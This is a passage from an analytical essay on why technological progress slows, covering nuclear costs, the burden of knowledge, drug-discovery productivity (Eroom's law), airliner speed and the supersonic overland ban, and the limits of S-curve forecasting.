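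Other countries' records suggest that links between parts are only part of the explanation. Construction costs were stable in Japan between 1980 and 2011, and in France they fell when the same firm built several plants of the same model. A Japanese reactor's pipes, pumps and shielding depend on one another much as an American reactor's do. The countries probably differed more in how often rules and plans changed during construction. Links between parts make such changes expensive, because a new rule about one pipe can force engineers to move the cables and supports around it. Together, regulation and design complexity can therefore raise costs more than either would alone.

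### The burden of knowledge

People have to understand a technology before they can improve it, and there is more to understand as it advances. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Benjamin Jones, 2009) argues that each generation of innovators therefore has more to learn than the one before. Innovators can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or specialise more narrowly, which means that they need teams to do what one person could once do alone.

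In Benjamin Jones's data, later inventors were older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in fields with more accumulated knowledge, as the theory predicts. More surprisingly, age at first invention varied little between fields. Jones suggests that people in knowledge-heavy fields specialise more instead of studying for longer.

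*Age and Great Invention* (2008) found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors make their main contributions at older ages than their counterparts did a century ago. They produce much less when young and don't make up for it by producing more after middle age. Someone who starts research at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of a 40-year career. The loss is greater if those five years are the most creative ones.

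This mechanism lowers research productivity even if good ideas are as common as ever. It could explain part of the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured, since the later researchers they counted might have had shorter careers and narrower expertise than those of the 1930s.

The trends are fairly well established. Even *against the burden of knowledge*, a blog post that argues against the theory, lists the rising age of academic authors, the growth of teams and the decline in people who work in several fields. But each trend has other possible causes. Young scientists may spend longer in training because permanent jobs are scarce, and teams may grow because equipment is expensive or email makes it easier to work with people far away. Knowledge also becomes easier to learn once someone has organised it well. Students now learn calculus from a textbook in a year or two, without reading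 the long arguments through which mathematicians worked it out.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake. They were responding to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that runaway progress in machine intelligence would begin around 2045.

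AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes the argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast computers, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. The complexity brake slows brain science, and Allen thought it slowed AI research too. Copying a brain doesn't avoid the problem, because a scan shows where the parts are but not how they behave. Allen and Greaves compared this to trying to simulate a bird's flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy, an example that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also uses.

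AI Impacts points out that the complexity brake argument lacks numbers. Even if each level of understanding is harder to reach than the last, that doesn't show how many levels are necessary or whether researchers will get through them by a given date. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) treats the complexity brake as a form of diminishing returns, in which problems get harder faster than the people or machines working on them improve.

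The part of the argument about building AI from scratch has held up poorly. Walsh noted in 2016 that recent advances in AI had come largely from bigger data sets and neural networks. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and their designers did not need a detailed theory of human thought to build them. Difficulty in understanding a system slows progress only when progress depends on that understanding. The argument remains more plausible for brain science and for areas of medicine where an effective treatment depends on knowing how a disease works.

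### What a smarter designer could change

A smarter designer could make progress faster by reducing the number of links between parts, as McNerney and colleagues suggest. Under their power law, if each change affects five parts, a hundred times as many attempts lower the cost by about 60%. If the designer first reorganises the system so that each change affects only two parts, the same number of attempts lowers the cost by 90%, and if the parts are independent, by 99%. A computer simulation could also speed up progress by screening out bad proposals. If it made real tests a hundred times as likely to succeed, it would bring the same gains as a hundred times as many attempts, so it too would help far more in a system with few links.

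Engineers call a system modular when its parts have few links and fit together in standard ways. Dividing a system into blocks does not always make it modular. Westinghouse's newer reactor design used prefabricated steel and concrete blocks to save work on site, but workers still had to weld them together and install pipes and cables. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the blocks did not raise productivity above that of earlier plants. If Whitney is right, physics also limits how far designers can separate the parts of a machine that carries a lot of power. They could still look for a different kind of machine, as solar engineers did when they stacked two junctions to exceed the efficiency limit of a single junction.

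The burden of knowledge looks easier for an AI system to reduce. A single system can draw on chemistry, structural engineering and building regulations at once, and its developers can copy it without training each copy. Thorstad, who is otherwise sceptical that AI could escape falling research productivity, accepts that it would help with this burden. Such a system might also notice that a change to the cooling would require a thicker shell, which specialists in separate offices could miss until late in the project. It would still depend on what people have written down or measured, and there may be no record of how an old plant's builders solved a problem on site.

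Better design does much less to shorten tests of a whole system. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate that stronger materials or automated construction could each cut the 2017 cost of a containment building by a little over a third. But regulators would probably want test data on the new materials, and researchers are still studying how 3D-printed metals crack, corrode and respond to radiation inside a reactor. Simulations can reduce the number of tests, but engineers have to check them against measurements first, especially where parts interact in unexpected ways. If a new plant takes six years to build and its main faults take another four to appear, engineers who wait for those results before starting the next design can learn from only four generations in 40 years.

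## Shrinking demand in drug discovery and air travel

A technology can also stop improving because the next improvement is worth too little to buyers. Demand for improvements can shrink even when sales of the product don't. Millions of people take pills that reduce stomach acid, but few of them would pay much more for a slightly better pill.

*Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), by the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and three co-authors, contrasts shrinking demand with fishing out. Many people in the industry blamed its troubles on companies having already found the easy drugs, which left only those that were harder to discover. The paper argues that a bigger problem was that existing drugs lowered the value of the ones still to be found.

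The two explanations affect different terms in a company's calculation:

expected profit = chance of success × value of a success − cost of the attempt

Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a project with a 10% chance of producing a drug worth $2 billion. Its expected profit is $100 million. If the easy discoveries run out and the chance falls to 4%, the company expects to lose $20 million and drops the project. It also drops the project if the chance stays at 10% but the drug would be worth only $800 million, because the expected loss is the same.

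### The "better than the Beatles" problem

Anti-ulcer drugs are one example in the 2012 paper. Drugs such as ranitidine and omeprazole suppress stomach acid well, and many manufacturers have sold them as cheap generics since their patents expired. A safe and effective new kind of acid suppressant that would have made a fortune in 1970 would now have to compete with these generics.

Suppose, for example, that curing an ulcer is worth 1,000 dollars, and that an old drug cures 90 patients in 100 while a new one cures 95. Without the old drug, buyers would pay up to 950 dollars for the new one. If the old drug is available for 20 dollars, they will pay at most 70, which is the old drug's price plus 50 dollars for the five extra cures per hundred patients. The new drug is better and may have been no harder to discover, but competition from the old one cuts the most buyers will pay for it by more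 than 90 percent.

Scannell and his co-authors called this the "better than the Beatles" problem. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* quotes their argument that songwriters would struggle if every new song had to beat the Beatles, the whole Beatles catalogue was free and nobody ever got bored with it. Listeners do get bored, so a new song can sell without being better than "Yesterday", but patients don't get bored with a drug that works. Oil companies also avoid the problem because their customers burn the oil they buy, whereas a good generic drug stays on the market for as long as anyone wants it.

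Part of the Beatles problem is fishing out. If a new drug has to beat the best existing one, the chance of success falls with every good drug that companies find, as it does in any search where only a new record counts. The fall in the value of a successful drug is the part due to demand. Scientific American's blogger extends the comparison to pure science, where physicists would have to be "better than Einstein". That problem is nearly all fishing out, since physicists would value an improvement on general relativity as much as ever.

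Good existing drugs also make new ones more expensive to test. When patients already have an effective treatment, researchers usually have to compare a new drug with it, or add the new drug to it, instead of comparing the new drug with a placebo. The difference they are looking for is then smaller, and the number of patients they need rises with the inverse square of that difference:

patients per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation of outcomes / difference between treatments)²

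If a drug beats a placebo by half a standard deviation, a trial with 64 patients in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. If it beats an existing drug by a tenth of a standard deviation, the trial needs 1,600 patients in each group for the same chance. The company pays for a trial 25 times as large to prove an improvement that buyers value less.

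### Eroom's law

Scannell and his co-authors were trying to explain a trend they named Eroom's law, a reference to Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. They divided the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each year by the industry's inflation-adjusted spending on research and development. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars halved about every nine years, falling about 80-fold in all.

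The decline has stopped. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has "bumped around flat" since 2010.

The measure has some weaknesses. It counts every approval equally, whether the drug is the first treatment for a fatal disease or the tenth for high blood pressure. It also adjusts spending for general inflation, whereas Bloom and colleagues adjust for wages. If scientists' wages doubled relative to other prices over those 60 years, higher pay would account for half of the rise in the cost of a drug, and the number of drugs per researcher would still have fallen 40-fold.

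According to Scannell, the drug industry earned stable and unusually high returns on its research from at least the 1960s until about 2000. At the pace of Eroom's law, the research cost of each new drug would have risen about 15-fold between 1965 and 2000. For returns to hold steady, the average new drug had to earn roughly 15 times as much. For most of the period, then, buyers were paying more and more for new drugs as a whole, even if they would pay little for a better treatment for a disease that doctors could already treat well.

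This limits how much shrinking demand can directly explain Eroom's law. Before 2000, the main effect of shrinking demand was probably to push companies out of well-treated diseases and into others where a successful drug would still be profitable. Returns have fallen since 2000, and Scannell thinks that in recent years they were probably below the cost of capital, the return investors could expect elsewhere at similar risk.

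### The other three main causes

Scannell and his co-authors listed three other causes besides the Beatles problem. They meant the list to prompt a more systematic analysis and did not calculate how much of the 80-fold fall each cause explains. Scannell told Lubroth that the list is still broadly right for 1950 to 2010.

One cause is the "cautious regulator". After thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendment of 1962, which required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Later scandals brought further requirements, and regulators rarely relaxed the old ones. Scannell would now rename this cause, because he thinks regulators mostly reflect what the public expects. He also points out that few people would want to go back to 1950, when doctors treated patients as "experimental material".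 A count of approvals doesn't measure the benefits of safer trials or of keeping harmful drugs off the market.

The "throw money at it" tendency is the habit of responding to problems with more staff and bigger budgets. High returns made this affordable, and in large companies a big budget was a sign of status. In the idea production function, this corresponds to a low λ, which means that extra researchers add little. Strong demand can make this worse. Scannell gives the example of cancer research, where high American prices have attracted so much money that many companies are testing drugs against the same few targets. He compares this to a gold rush and suspects that average returns are poor, though he has not seen a proper analysis.

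The "basic research–brute force" bias is the tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and the mass screening of chemicals raise the chance that a drug will work in people. The share of drugs that succeed in clinical trials stayed flat for about fifty years while these tools improved enormously. About 90% of the projects that reach human trials still fail.

Drug companies may have lost an informative way of testing compounds, as research on ulcers shows. In the early 1970s the chemist Brian Warrington, one of Scannell's co-authors, worked with James Black on the drugs that first controlled stomach acid. Scannell recalls that they tested some compounds in live animals, where they could measure acid production, side effects and how the body handled the drug all at once. Each round of tests was slow and covered very few compounds, but they learned a great deal from it. By the 1990s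 companies usually began by screening for the chemicals that bound most tightly to a single protein, and often ended up with compounds that were bad in every other way. This part of the diagnosis later led Scannell and Bosley to calculate the value of a slightly better test.

Only the Beatles problem, then, is mainly about demand. The other three concern rules, wasted effort and poor judgement of candidates.

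### Low-hanging fruit and harder diseases

Scannell and his co-authors accepted that low-hanging fruit might contribute to Eroom's law but ranked it below their four main causes. One reason was that many drug targets, the molecules in the body that drugs act on, were still unexploited. The industry was exploiting only a few new ones a year, and at that pace it had enough left for many decades.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of targets is a poor guide to how hard they are. Drug companies could have used up most of the easy ones even if thousands remain untried.

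A better objection to the low-hanging fruit explanation is that people tend to call a discovery easy once someone has made it. Without an independent measure of difficulty, the explanation fits any slowdown. The ulcer example is useful here because it describes discoveries that companies could probably make but have little reason to pursue.

In *The productivity crisis in pharmaceutical R&D* (2011), Fabio Pammolli and colleagues used a database of more than 28,000 compounds that companies had investigated since 1990. They found that the industry had increasingly concentrated its research in areas with a high risk of failure, where patients lacked good treatments and the biological mechanisms were largely unexploited. This is what the Beatles problem predicts, because companies leave diseases that cheap drugs already treat for ones where a new drug would be valuable.

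Such a shift can lower research productivity even if no disease becomes harder to treat. Suppose one in five projects succeeds for easier diseases and one in 20 for harder ones. If companies move from spending 80% of their effort on the easier diseases to spending 20%, the overall success rate falls from 17% to 8%. Even if they abandon the easier diseases completely, it can't fall below 5%. The shift could account for a large part of an 80-fold fall in productivity only if the harder diseases were far harder.

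Moving to harder diseases is itself a kind of fishing out if companies are searching for profitable drugs. They treated the easier diseases first, and each success now takes more work.

The objection is largely right, but the distinction still matters for predicting the effect of a change. If every ulcer drug on the market disappeared, companies would quickly make new ones, because demand would return and the chemistry is within their reach. Companies left ulcers because demand shrank, whereas they have done so badly with Alzheimer's because the biology is difficult. A better searcher would help directly with Alzheimer's, but it would help with ulcers only if it made the drugs cheaper to develop.

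### Airliner speed and the physics of drag

Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster more than half a century ago. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at a little over 80% of the speed of sound. The Boeing 787, in service since 2011, cruises at about 85%. Concorde carried passengers at Mach 2 (twice the speed of sound, or about 1,350 miles an hour) from 1976 to 2003. It halved the flight time between New York and London, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026).

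Leaving out Concorde, airliner speed plotted against time forms an S-curve that flattens just below the speed of sound. Physics makes this a natural place to stop, though Concorde showed that airliners could fly faster. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it reaches the speed of sound while the aircraft is still slower. Shock waves form in this fast air and add to the drag, which rises steeply as the aircraft approaches Mach 1.

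Engineers describe the cost with the ratio of lift to drag. In level flight, lift equals weight, so:

thrust needed = weight / (lift-to-drag ratio)

A large subsonic airliner has a lift-to-drag ratio of about 17 or more, while Concorde's was about 7 at Mach 2. Concorde therefore needed more than twice as much thrust per tonne of aircraft. Jet engines are more efficient at high speed, which offset some of this disadvantage. But Concorde carried only about 100 passengers, so each fare had to cover a lot of fuel.

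Drag makes flying faster more expensive, but it does not set a maximum speed for jets or other aircraft. Whether an airline should fly faster depends on how much passengers will pay for the extra speed.

### What an hour is worth

Each doubling of speed saves half as much time as the one before. The next table shows this for a flight of 5,600 kilometres, roughly the distance from New York to London, ignoring climb and descent. The last column shows the most a traveller who values time at 100 dollars an hour would pay for the extra speed.

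| Cruising speed | Flight time | Time saved by the latest doubling | Value to the traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 km/h | 12.4 hours | – | – |
| 900 km/h | 6.2 hours | 6.2 hours | $620 |
| 1,800 km/h | 3.1 hours | 3.1 hours | $310 |
| 3,600 km/h | 1.6 hours | 1.6 hours | $160 |

When airlines replaced propeller aircraft with jets, they doubled their speed from about 450 to 900 km/h. Doubling it again would have been worth half as much to the same traveller and would have required flying faster than sound, and the cost of added speed jumps at the sound barrier. Faster aircraft also don't shorten the trip to the airport or the queue at security.

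Rising incomes, however, should increase demand for speed, because people who earn more usually value their time more. If income per person grows by 2% a year, it more than triples in 60 years. On that basis, the step to 1,800 km/h should be worth more today than the step to 900 was in 1960. But airlines have made the hours on board less unpleasant, with films, internet access and, for those who pay, beds. Cheaper tickets have also brought in many passengers who would rather save money than time. It isn't clear whether demand for speed has shrunk since the 1960s or was never large enough to cover the cost of supersonic flight.

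There is little evidence on what people would pay for supersonic flights. Белкин (2026), in *Эксперт назвал возможную цену на сверхзвуковые пассажирские перелеты*, interviewed Alexander Efremov, a professor at the Moscow Aviation Institute, who says Concorde's fares ranged from $5,000 to $20,000 at different times. The American company Boom Supersonic is aiming for about $5,000 on Overture, the supersonic airliner it is developing. Efremov expects business-class passengers to switch, but this is his opinion rather than a survey finding.

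A rough calculation shows why he picks that group. Suppose the faster flight saves three and a half hours and costs 5,000 dollars. A passenger who would otherwise pay 4,000 dollars for business class pays a little under 300 dollars extra for each hour saved, while one who would otherwise pay 600 dollars for economy pays more than 1,200 dollars extra per hour.

### The ban on supersonic flight over land

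Regulation also slows progress, separately from physical limits, exhausted ideas, design complexity and shrinking demand. A rule can stop an improvement that is physically possible, already designed and wanted by buyers. Nuclear safety rules and drug trials, for example, raise costs. The United States went further with airliners and banned supersonic flight over its territory.

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces shock waves that people on the ground hear as a boom like thunder. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) arranged for military aircraft to produce 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in six months to see how the public would react. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) describes the test as a major catalyst for the end of supersonic travel over the country. In 1971 Congress cancelled funding for Boeing's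 supersonic airliner, the 2707, and in 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over land.

The ban reduced demand for supersonic aircraft without changing what passengers wanted. Airlines could fly them at full speed between New York and London but not between New York and Los Angeles, so manufacturers could expect fewer sales. If developing an aircraft costs $10 billion, a manufacturer that sells 100 has to recover $100 million of that from each one, while a manufacturer that sells 500 has to recover only $20 million.

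The ban can't be the whole explanation. Boeing lost its funding two years before the ban, although the public's dislike of sonic booms contributed to both decisions. And Concorde could fly supersonically over the Atlantic for 27 years, on one of the busiest and richest routes in the world, yet no manufacturer built a successor.

The US government is now trying to remove the ban. In June 2025 the president ordered the FAA to repeal it by 3 December that year, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The agency missed that date and published a proposal on 2 July 2026. The proposal, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), would let operators exceed Mach 1 if they showed that the boom's pressure at the ground would not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with nearly 2 for Concorde.

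The new limit follows the purpose of the old rule more closely. The FAA's aim in 1973 was to protect people from booms, and it restricted speed because nobody could then control a boom reliably or say how loud a boom the public would accept. Pilots can now keep the boom off the ground with a technique called Mach cutoff:

1. Sound travels at about 295 metres per second in the cold air where airliners cruise and about 340 in the warmer air near the ground.
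2. As a shock wave descends into warmer air, it bends back upwards.
3. If the aircraft is flying only slightly faster than sound, the wave turns round before it reaches the ground. In still air the limit is about 340/295, or Mach 1.15.

Boom demonstrated the technique with a small test aircraft, the XB-1, in February 2025. On a flight of 4,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from New York to Los Angeles, flying at Mach 1.15 instead of Mach 0.85 would save only a little over an hour. Overture's planned cruising speed is Mach 1.7, so it would have to slow down over land. NASA is studying aircraft whose shape softens the sonic boom, but the proposal would hold them to the same limit.

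The ban on supersonic flight over land was still in force in late 2026, and the FAA was still considering the change in mid-November (Daleo 2026, *Spaceports Propose Texas-New Mexico Supersonic Test Corridor*). The presidential order requires final noise standards by 6 June 2027. The FAA also has yet to set limits for take-off and landing, and does not expect manufacturers to apply for approval of a new design until it does. Congress has also been considering a bill on the subject, which was awaiting action in the Senate when Weitering (2026) described the FAA's proposal in *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land*.

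### Cheaper improvements and unmet wants

A smarter designer can't make people value an improvement more, but can make it so cheap that even people who value it only slightly will buy it. For example, a traveller who would happily spend three more hours watching films won't pay 1,000 dollars to save those hours, whatever the advances in aerodynamics.

If a million patients a year took the ulcer drug for ten years, and buyers paid the maximum of 70 dollars for a course that cost 20 dollars to make, the drug would bring in 500 million dollars above the cost of production. A company would develop it for 300 million dollars but not for 2 billion. To lower the development cost that far, the company would have to save money on the expensive steps. Even if an AI system designed the molecule for free, the company would still have to run a trial with several thousand patients, because it takes that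 many to detect such a small improvement over the old drug.

Scannell also expects that if AI makes some steps of drug research much cheaper, the companies that control the remaining bottlenecks will take more of the profit, while the returns of the system as a whole may change relatively little.

Demand can also be weak for tools that would improve research. Scannell describes cancer researchers who knew that their laboratory models were poor but saw little profit in improving them. Once a company publishes early results in patients, competitors learn which target it chose and can make drugs against it without paying for the better model. That model might therefore be worth much less to the company that would have to fund it than to patients, who could benefit a great deal.

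Companies may also fail to see what a better test is worth. Scannell complains that the usual financial models of a drug project include the chance of passing each stage but not the quality of the decision made there. He and John Mellnik proposed splitting that chance in two:

chance of passing = share of good drugs × chance that a good drug passes + share of bad drugs × chance that a bad drug passes

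Suppose one candidate in ten is good, and good drugs pass a trial 80% of the time while bad ones pass 30% of the time. Then 35% of candidates pass, and 23% of those are good. If a better trial passes only 15% of the bad drugs, the share that are good rises to 37%. But the overall pass rate falls from 35% to 21.5%, so in a model based only on the pass rate, the better trial would count as a setback. A smarter designer could show buyers what an improvement is already worth to them.

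Companies can also get around weak demand by finding something that people want and don't have. The best recent example in medicine is GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. Companies selling them for weight loss did not have to compete with a cheap generic that worked nearly as well. Scannell thinks GLP-1 sales are large enough to skew the economics of the whole industry, and may be the main reason its returns have risen a little in the last year or two.

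Boom is trying something similar with its engine. *Повернення надзвукової авіації* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that Boom decided to develop its own engine after Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and three other engine makers declined to join. In November 2026 it ran the engine's core for the first time. *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports that, before the core flies, the company plans to sell it in 42-megawatt gas turbines that generate electricity for AI data centres. The turbine and the aircraft engine will share more than three-quarters of the core's parts. Customers who urgently want electricity would help pay for an engine that airline passengers alone might not support.

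Airlines have placed 130 orders and provisional orders for Overture, which suggests they see some demand for speed, though a provisional order commits an airline to much less than a purchase does. United is one of those airlines, and its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October that the aircraft would not be ready by its 2029 target date, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026).

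## Telling the causes apart from the record

Airliners stopped getting faster just below the speed of sound, but a graph of their speeds doesn't show how much drag, passengers' budgets and the ban on sonic booms each contributed. Other flattening curves are just as ambiguous. This makes forecasting harder, because technologies that slowed in the same way can develop very differently afterward.

### Four histories behind one curve

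Suppose a machine's performance rises by 10 points in one year, 5 the next, then 2.5, then 1.25. Three different histories would produce exactly these gains.

- **Ceiling.** The machine started 20 points below a ceiling. A team with a steady budget of $10 million a year closes half of the remaining gap each year.
- **Shrinking demand.** Each million dollars still buys one point, as it always has. But buyers are losing interest, so the company halves the budget every year, from $10 million to $5 million, $2.5 million and $1.25 million.
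- **Design complexity.** The budget stays at $10 million, but each year's version adds links between the parts. The cost of a one-point improvement doubles every year, from $1 million to $2 million, $4 million and $8 million.

Fishing out produces a slightly different series. Suppose the team uses its $10 million a year to test 1,000 designs each year, and had already tested 1,000 before the record began. If the quality of the designs follows a distribution with an exponential tail, the expected best design improves with the logarithm of the total number of tests, so the yearly gains are proportional to ln(2/1), ln(3/2), ln(4/3) and ln(5/4). If the first gain is 10 points, the next three are 5.8, 4.2 and 3.2.

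Anyone could tell the two series apart with perfect data, but real measurements contain errors. If each yearly gain has a random error of about 2 points (one standard deviation), an analyst who knew both series in advance and only had to pick which one produced the data would be wrong about a quarter of the time. With eight years of data, the analyst would still be wrong about one time in eight. Real analysts would do worse because they don't know the possible series in advance.

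The forecasts for the fifth year differ far more than the histories do:

| Cause | Gain if nothing changes | Gain with a budget of $10 million | Gain with a budget of $160 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.25 |
| Shrinking demand | 0.6 | 10 | 160 |
| Design complexity | 0.6 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Fishing out | 2.6 | 2.6 | 20.7 |

If the cause is a ceiling, only 1.25 points remain to be gained, however much anyone spends. If the cause is shrinking demand, restoring the original budget brings back gains of 10 points a year. If the cause is complexity, money still buys progress, but at 16 times the original price, and the price will keep doubling unless someone redesigns the machine to have fewer links.

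The complexity case differs from the ceiling case only because every new version adds links, however small its improvement. If the cost of a point depended only on performance, this record would fit a cost of 20/(20 − y) million dollars per point, where y is the number of points gained so far. That cost grows without limit as y approaches 20, so 20 would be a ceiling.

### What a fitted curve shows about the ceiling

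Forecasters often estimate a ceiling by fitting an S-curve to past data. In the example, any smooth curve that fits the four gains well levels off about 20 points above the start. That ceiling is right for the first machine but badly wrong for the one whose budget shrank.

Even when a technology is growing towards a ceiling, early data contain little information about where the ceiling is. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why. In the logistic equation, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A technology that would grow by 20% a year with no ceiling grows by 19% when it has reached 5% of its ceiling. If the ceiling were twice as high, it would be growing by 19.5%. A forecaster has to detect that half-point difference in noisy data to avoid a twofold error in the ceiling.

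Other S-curves show no sign of their ceiling until growth slows. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, then start to slow. Even with perfect measurements of performance up to 50, a forecaster could not distinguish a curve with a ceiling of 100 from one with a ceiling of 1,000. This can happen in practice when early and late customers behave differently, because sales to enthusiasts may be no guide to how many other people will ever buy the product.

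Forecasts from fitted curves therefore tend to go wrong in the same direction, putting the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at roughly twice the current level. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have been forecasting an imminent peak ever since, while production has kept rising. A paper published in July 2020 predicted that Covid-19 would infect 14.12 million people in total. Little more than a year later, there had been at least ten times as many cases.

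Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured the uncertainty in a study with Alain Debecker. They generated artificial data from logistic curves, added errors and fitted some 35,000 curves to the results. When the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling was within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. (Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the confidence as 95% for much the same conditions.)

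A 20% error in the estimated ceiling causes a larger percentage error in the headroom. If performance is now 50 and the estimated ceiling is 100, give or take 20, the headroom is 50, give or take 20, which is an error of 40%. The rule is also hard to apply, because a forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can't know whether the data cover half of the curve. Modis and Debecker also knew that their data came from a logistic curve, which nobody knows about a real technology.

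Modis has fitted more than 15,000 S-curves to real data and warns that every fitting program is biased towards a low ceiling. He compensates by making several fits and keeping the highest sensible answer. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which was within the expected error. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) points out that a fit becomes reliable only when most of the development is over and little is left to forecast.

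AI researchers are having the same argument about their own field. The research organisation METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-4's was about four minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR fitted an exponential curve to the results. In February, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-curves to the same data and predicted a plateau in the near future. Its S-shaped model had smaller errors than the two alternatives it was compared with, but a good fit to past data is weak evidence of a ceiling, and the paper put one of its turning points just ahead of the present, where such fits usually put it. The AI proofs of October and November came after that forecast and are hard to reconcile with a general plateau, although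 they involve different skills from METR's software tasks.

### Evidence that separates the causes

The best evidence of a ceiling is a calculation that doesn't use the curve. For example, engineers can work out from conservation of energy that the best gas-fed ammonia plants can save at most a third of their energy. They don't need records of how much older plants used. If physicists calculated that the machine in the example could never gain more than 20 points, the flattening would need little further explanation. If they calculated a limit of 1,000 points, a hard ceiling could not be the cause, though a ceiling on that kind of design still could. Such a calculation can be wrong if the numbers in it are wrong, as happened when experts underestimated optical lithography.

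Shrinking demand is the easiest cause to identify from data on research effort. In the example, the company's accounts would show that spending had halved every year and that each million dollars still bought one point. They would not distinguish the other three causes, which all lower research productivity. Spending can also fall because progress has slowed, if managers give up on a technology that keeps disappointing them. If yearly data show that the budget fell before the gains did, lack of money is the more likely cause, and if the gains fell first, the managers were probably reacting to the slowdown.

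A new tool can help tell the causes apart. Suppose that in the fifth year someone invents a method that makes every research dollar go ten times as far. The team held back by a ceiling gains at most 1.25 points. The team running out of ideas can test 10,000 designs instead of 1,000 and gains about 16 points. The underfunded team and the team with the tangled design both gain 6.25 points, but we can tell them apart by their accounts. Tools that do only one thing are more informative. If a simulator helps a team find much better individual parts but the complete machine hardly improves, the links between the parts are probably the obstacle.

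Comparing teams is another way to test for a ceiling, because a ceiling applies to everyone using the same kind of design. Clayton Christensen did this for disk drives in a 1992 study, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*. A disk drive stores data as magnetised regions on a spinning disk, which a part called the head reads and writes. For years manufacturers made the heads from ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, and coated the disks with particles of iron oxide. Many engineers expected these parts to reach their limits, so their companies spent heavily on replacing them with thin metal films.

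Christensen found that progress with the old parts followed S-curves, but the curves levelled off at different points in different firms. Some manufacturers got far higher storage densities than others out of the same kinds of parts, so the weaker firms had not stalled at a limit of ferrite or iron oxide. He suggested that the forecast itself might have caused some of the stalling, since a firm that expects a part to mature moves its engineers to the replacement, and the old part stops improving. The firms that switched early gained no strategic advantage over those that kept refining what they had. Complete drives kept getting denser throughout because manufacturers both improved and replaced the parts.

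Such comparisons work better for ruling out a ceiling than for finding one. If one firm stalls at 20 points and a rival with the same parts reaches 35, the ceiling is at least 35 and may be much higher. If every firm stalls at 20, a ceiling is more likely, but the firms may share a supplier or a mistaken belief. In the late 1970s, nearly all lithography experts accepted the same wrong figure for the lens. A gap between two firms also doesn't explain why the weaker one stalled. It may have spent less, searched in a worse place or built a more tangled product.

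Shrinking demand shows up in what customers will pay for a better version. *A Demand-Based Perspective on Technology Life Cycles* (Adner, 2004) proposes drawing an S-curve for the value customers place on performance next to the usual one for the technology. The demand curve can flatten first. *Technology Evolution* (2012) uses a computer simulation to show that differences between customers and the declining value of each further improvement can produce the familiar technology life cycle without any change in what engineers can do. It calls customers who already have all the performance they need "technologically satisfied".

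An analyst can compare the prices of two versions that differ mainly in performance. If buyers paid $100 for an extra point of performance in the first year and will pay only $12 in the fourth, demand has shrunk. If they will still pay $100, something else is slowing the technology. Competition complicates the comparison because it can push down the price of an improvement that customers value as much as ever. Surveys, auctions and the behaviour of customers who have no alternative supplier can help distinguish this from a fall in demand.

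### Whether ideas or growth became harder to find

The same problem affects the best-known evidence that progress is slowing. Bloom and colleagues divided economic growth by research effort, found that the ratio had fallen a lot, and described this as ideas getting harder to find. Their calculation treats growth as a measure of ideas. If companies were finding as many ideas as ever but something else was holding back growth, the ratio would fall in the same way.

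Fort and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities by asking whether research still produced patents, their measure of ideas, and whether patents were still associated with growth. They used confidential Census Bureau records to follow American companies from 1977 to 2021 and matched the companies to their patents. The matched records cover between 85% and 89% of patents with an American owner. These companies' research spending nearly tripled after adjusting for inflation, while the growth of sales per worker stayed roughly flat, which is the same puzzle that Bloom and colleagues described.

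| Measure | Late 1970s to early 1980s | 2012 to 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Patents per dollar of research (first period = 1) | 1 | About 1.5 |
| Increase in a firm's patents when its research spending is 10% higher | 2.5% | Nearly 5% |
| Extra growth in sales per worker when a firm's stock of patents grows 10 percentage points faster | 1.2 points | 3.7 points |

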